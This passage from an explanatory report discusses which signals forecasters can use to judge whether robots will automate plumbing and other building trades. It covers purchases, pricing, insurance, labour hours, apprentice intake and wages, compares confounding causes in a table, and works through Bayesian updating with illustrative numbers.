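Repeat purchases show that contractors found a robot worth having, not just that they were curious about it. A plumbing firm with four employees may never need two robots, so renewing a lease at full price should also count. Sixteen per cent of contractors told BuiltWorlds that they regularly use site robots, but this is weak evidence because regular use doesn't show who paid or whether they would pay again. Public money can also distort purchases, as Singapore's tender requirements may have done.

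Repeat purchases of robots for ceiling drilling or floor marking would show that single-task robots pay for themselves, but would be little evidence that robots can do plumbing repairs. Forecasters therefore need to record which task each customer bought the robot for.

A fixed price for a finished job, as in Minevich's "Labor-as-a-Service", is stronger evidence than a low price for a robot. Humanoid makers don't yet price their robots this way. Agility charges by the month, and Salvador reports that 1X is taking orders for its home robot at $20,000, or $499 a month, with remote experts available for difficult tasks. But a firm offering tap replacements at $100 could be losing money to attract customers, or relying on remote operators. The price becomes convincing when rivals match it and the firm's accounts show a profit.

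Insurers have a financial reason to judge robot work carefully, but they will be slow to judge it without a claims record. They may also accept it only because a licensed plumber checks every joint, in which case people would still do much of the labour. The strongest signal of this kind is a standard premium and a normal warranty for robot work that people inspect no more often than they inspect a plumber's work. British insurers' caution about modular homes shows that acceptance can lag behind the technology even when people do most of the work.

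### Hours, apprentices and wages

Labor hours per unit of output measure automation most directly. For plumbing, the unit could be a replaced tap or a new bathroom of a standard design. By Potter's figures, US housebuilding takes about as many labor hours per square foot as it did in the 1960s, so national data show no sign of automation yet.

Apprentice intake could fall before employment does, because an employer who takes on an apprentice expects to have work for that person in four or five years. The latest US figure, from Lake, is about 150,000 entrants in 2025. If intake fell for three years while building activity rose, that would be worth investigating. But intake could also fall because news about robots discouraged applicants, even if the robots didn't work.

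The useful measure of wages is pay relative to other workers. In May 2025 the median plumber earned 25 per cent more than the median US worker, the median electrician 24 per cent more and the median carpenter 19 per cent more. General repairers earned 3 per cent less. Robots could raise or lower this relative pay, depending on whether they took over the expert parts of the job. Electricians' pay could also fall without robots if AI reduced office hiring and more young people trained as electricians, increasing competition for work.

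### How slumps and booms confuse the picture

Employment alone can't distinguish automation from the building cycle. The table shows what each cause would usually do.

| Cause | Amount of work | Hours on the same kind of job | Apprentice intake | Relative wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction slump | Falls | Little change | Falls | Fall |
| Data-centre boom | Rises | Little change | Rises | Rise, especially for electricians |
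| Prefabrication | Steady or rises | Fall on site | Probably falls | Either way |
| Robots | Steady or rises | Fall | Probably falls | Either way |

If robots cut the labour needed for each unit of electrical work by 20 per cent while data centres increased the amount of work by 40 per cent, employment would still rise by 12 per cent, and the effect of the robots would not be visible in job counts alone. If a slump instead cut the amount of work by 20 per cent without any automation, employment would fall by 20 per cent, and the fall could be mistaken for the effect of robots.

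A data centre boom can reduce the average hours per unit even without robots. Suppose that installing 100 metres of cable takes 10 hours in a house and 5 in a data centre, where the runs are long and repetitive. If data centres grew from 20 to 50 per cent of all cable installed, the average would fall 17 per cent, from 9 hours to 7.5, although no electrician worked any faster. Forecasters therefore need to compare hours on the same kind of job. Even then, prefabrication and robots would both reduce the hours, so forecasters also need to know what the crews are using.

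### Weak signals

Even accurate news about robots can be a poor reason to change a forecast, because some of it would be nearly as likely to appear if robots were not about to learn the trades.

- **Edited videos.** Developers choose which attempt to show. Rivière and Denain found that demonstrations of bedroom tidying often ran at up to ten times their real speed. An uncut video with every failure left in is much better evidence.
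- **Funding rounds.** Investors valued Physical Intelligence at $2.4 billion in November 2024, $5.6 billion a year later and a reported $11.5 billion in 2026. They could be right about warehouses and laundries even if robots never fit a pipe.
- **Pilot counts.** At a BMW plant in South Carolina, a Figure humanoid moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in about 1,250 hours, according to Salvador. That is good evidence about loading parts for welding, at about 72 an hour, but BMW added safety barriers and the parts were new. Ten such pilots would add little to a forecast about repairs.
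- **Units shipped.** Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Most follow scripts, and the total doesn't distinguish them from robots that learn. Shipments of humanoids also include machines that customers buy for research or display.

### Updating a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much a signal should change a forecast. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, and the rule is:

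new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if the forecast is true ÷ chance of the signal if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that, by December 2036, a commercially available robot will complete nine in ten ordinary plumbing repairs in occupied homes without help. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. These numbers are illustrative.

Within two years, an independent laboratory reports that a robot replaced worn taps and valves in 80 of 100 unfamiliar homes, with every attempt on video. The forecaster had thought this result 40 per cent likely if the forecast was true and 5 per cent likely if it was false. The result is therefore eight times as likely if the forecast is true, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67 per cent.

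A plumbing-robot company then raises $1 billion. The forecaster had put the chance of such a round at 90 per cent if the forecast was true and, because investors fund many companies that fail, at 75 per cent if it was false. The ratio of these two chances is only 1.2, so the odds rise to 2.4 and the probability to 71 per cent.

| What the forecaster observes | Ratio | Probability, starting from 20% |
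|---|---|---|
| Funding round only | 1.2 | 23% |
| Successful home test only | 8 | 67% |
| Both, if they are independent | 9.6 | 71% |
| No successful home test within two years | 0.63 | 14% |

The absence of the strong signal is also evidence against the forecast. The forecaster had put the chance of the signal not appearing at 60 per cent if the forecast was true and 95 per cent if it was false, so two years without the signal should lower the forecast's probability to 14 per cent.

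The updated probability is sensitive to the chance of a false alarm. If a home test had a 15 per cent chance of succeeding when the forecast was false, instead of 5 per cent, a success would raise the forecast's probability only to 40 per cent. Forecasters should therefore write down the chance of success if the forecast is true and if it is false before they see the result, when they are less tempted to adjust these estimates.

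Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the signals are independent. If investors put in the $1 billion because they had read the laboratory's report, the funding adds almost no evidence, and the probability should stay near 67 per cent. Ten weak signals, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability from 20 to 61 per cent if they were independent, but ten funding rounds during a single period of investor enthusiasm may deserve little more weight than one.
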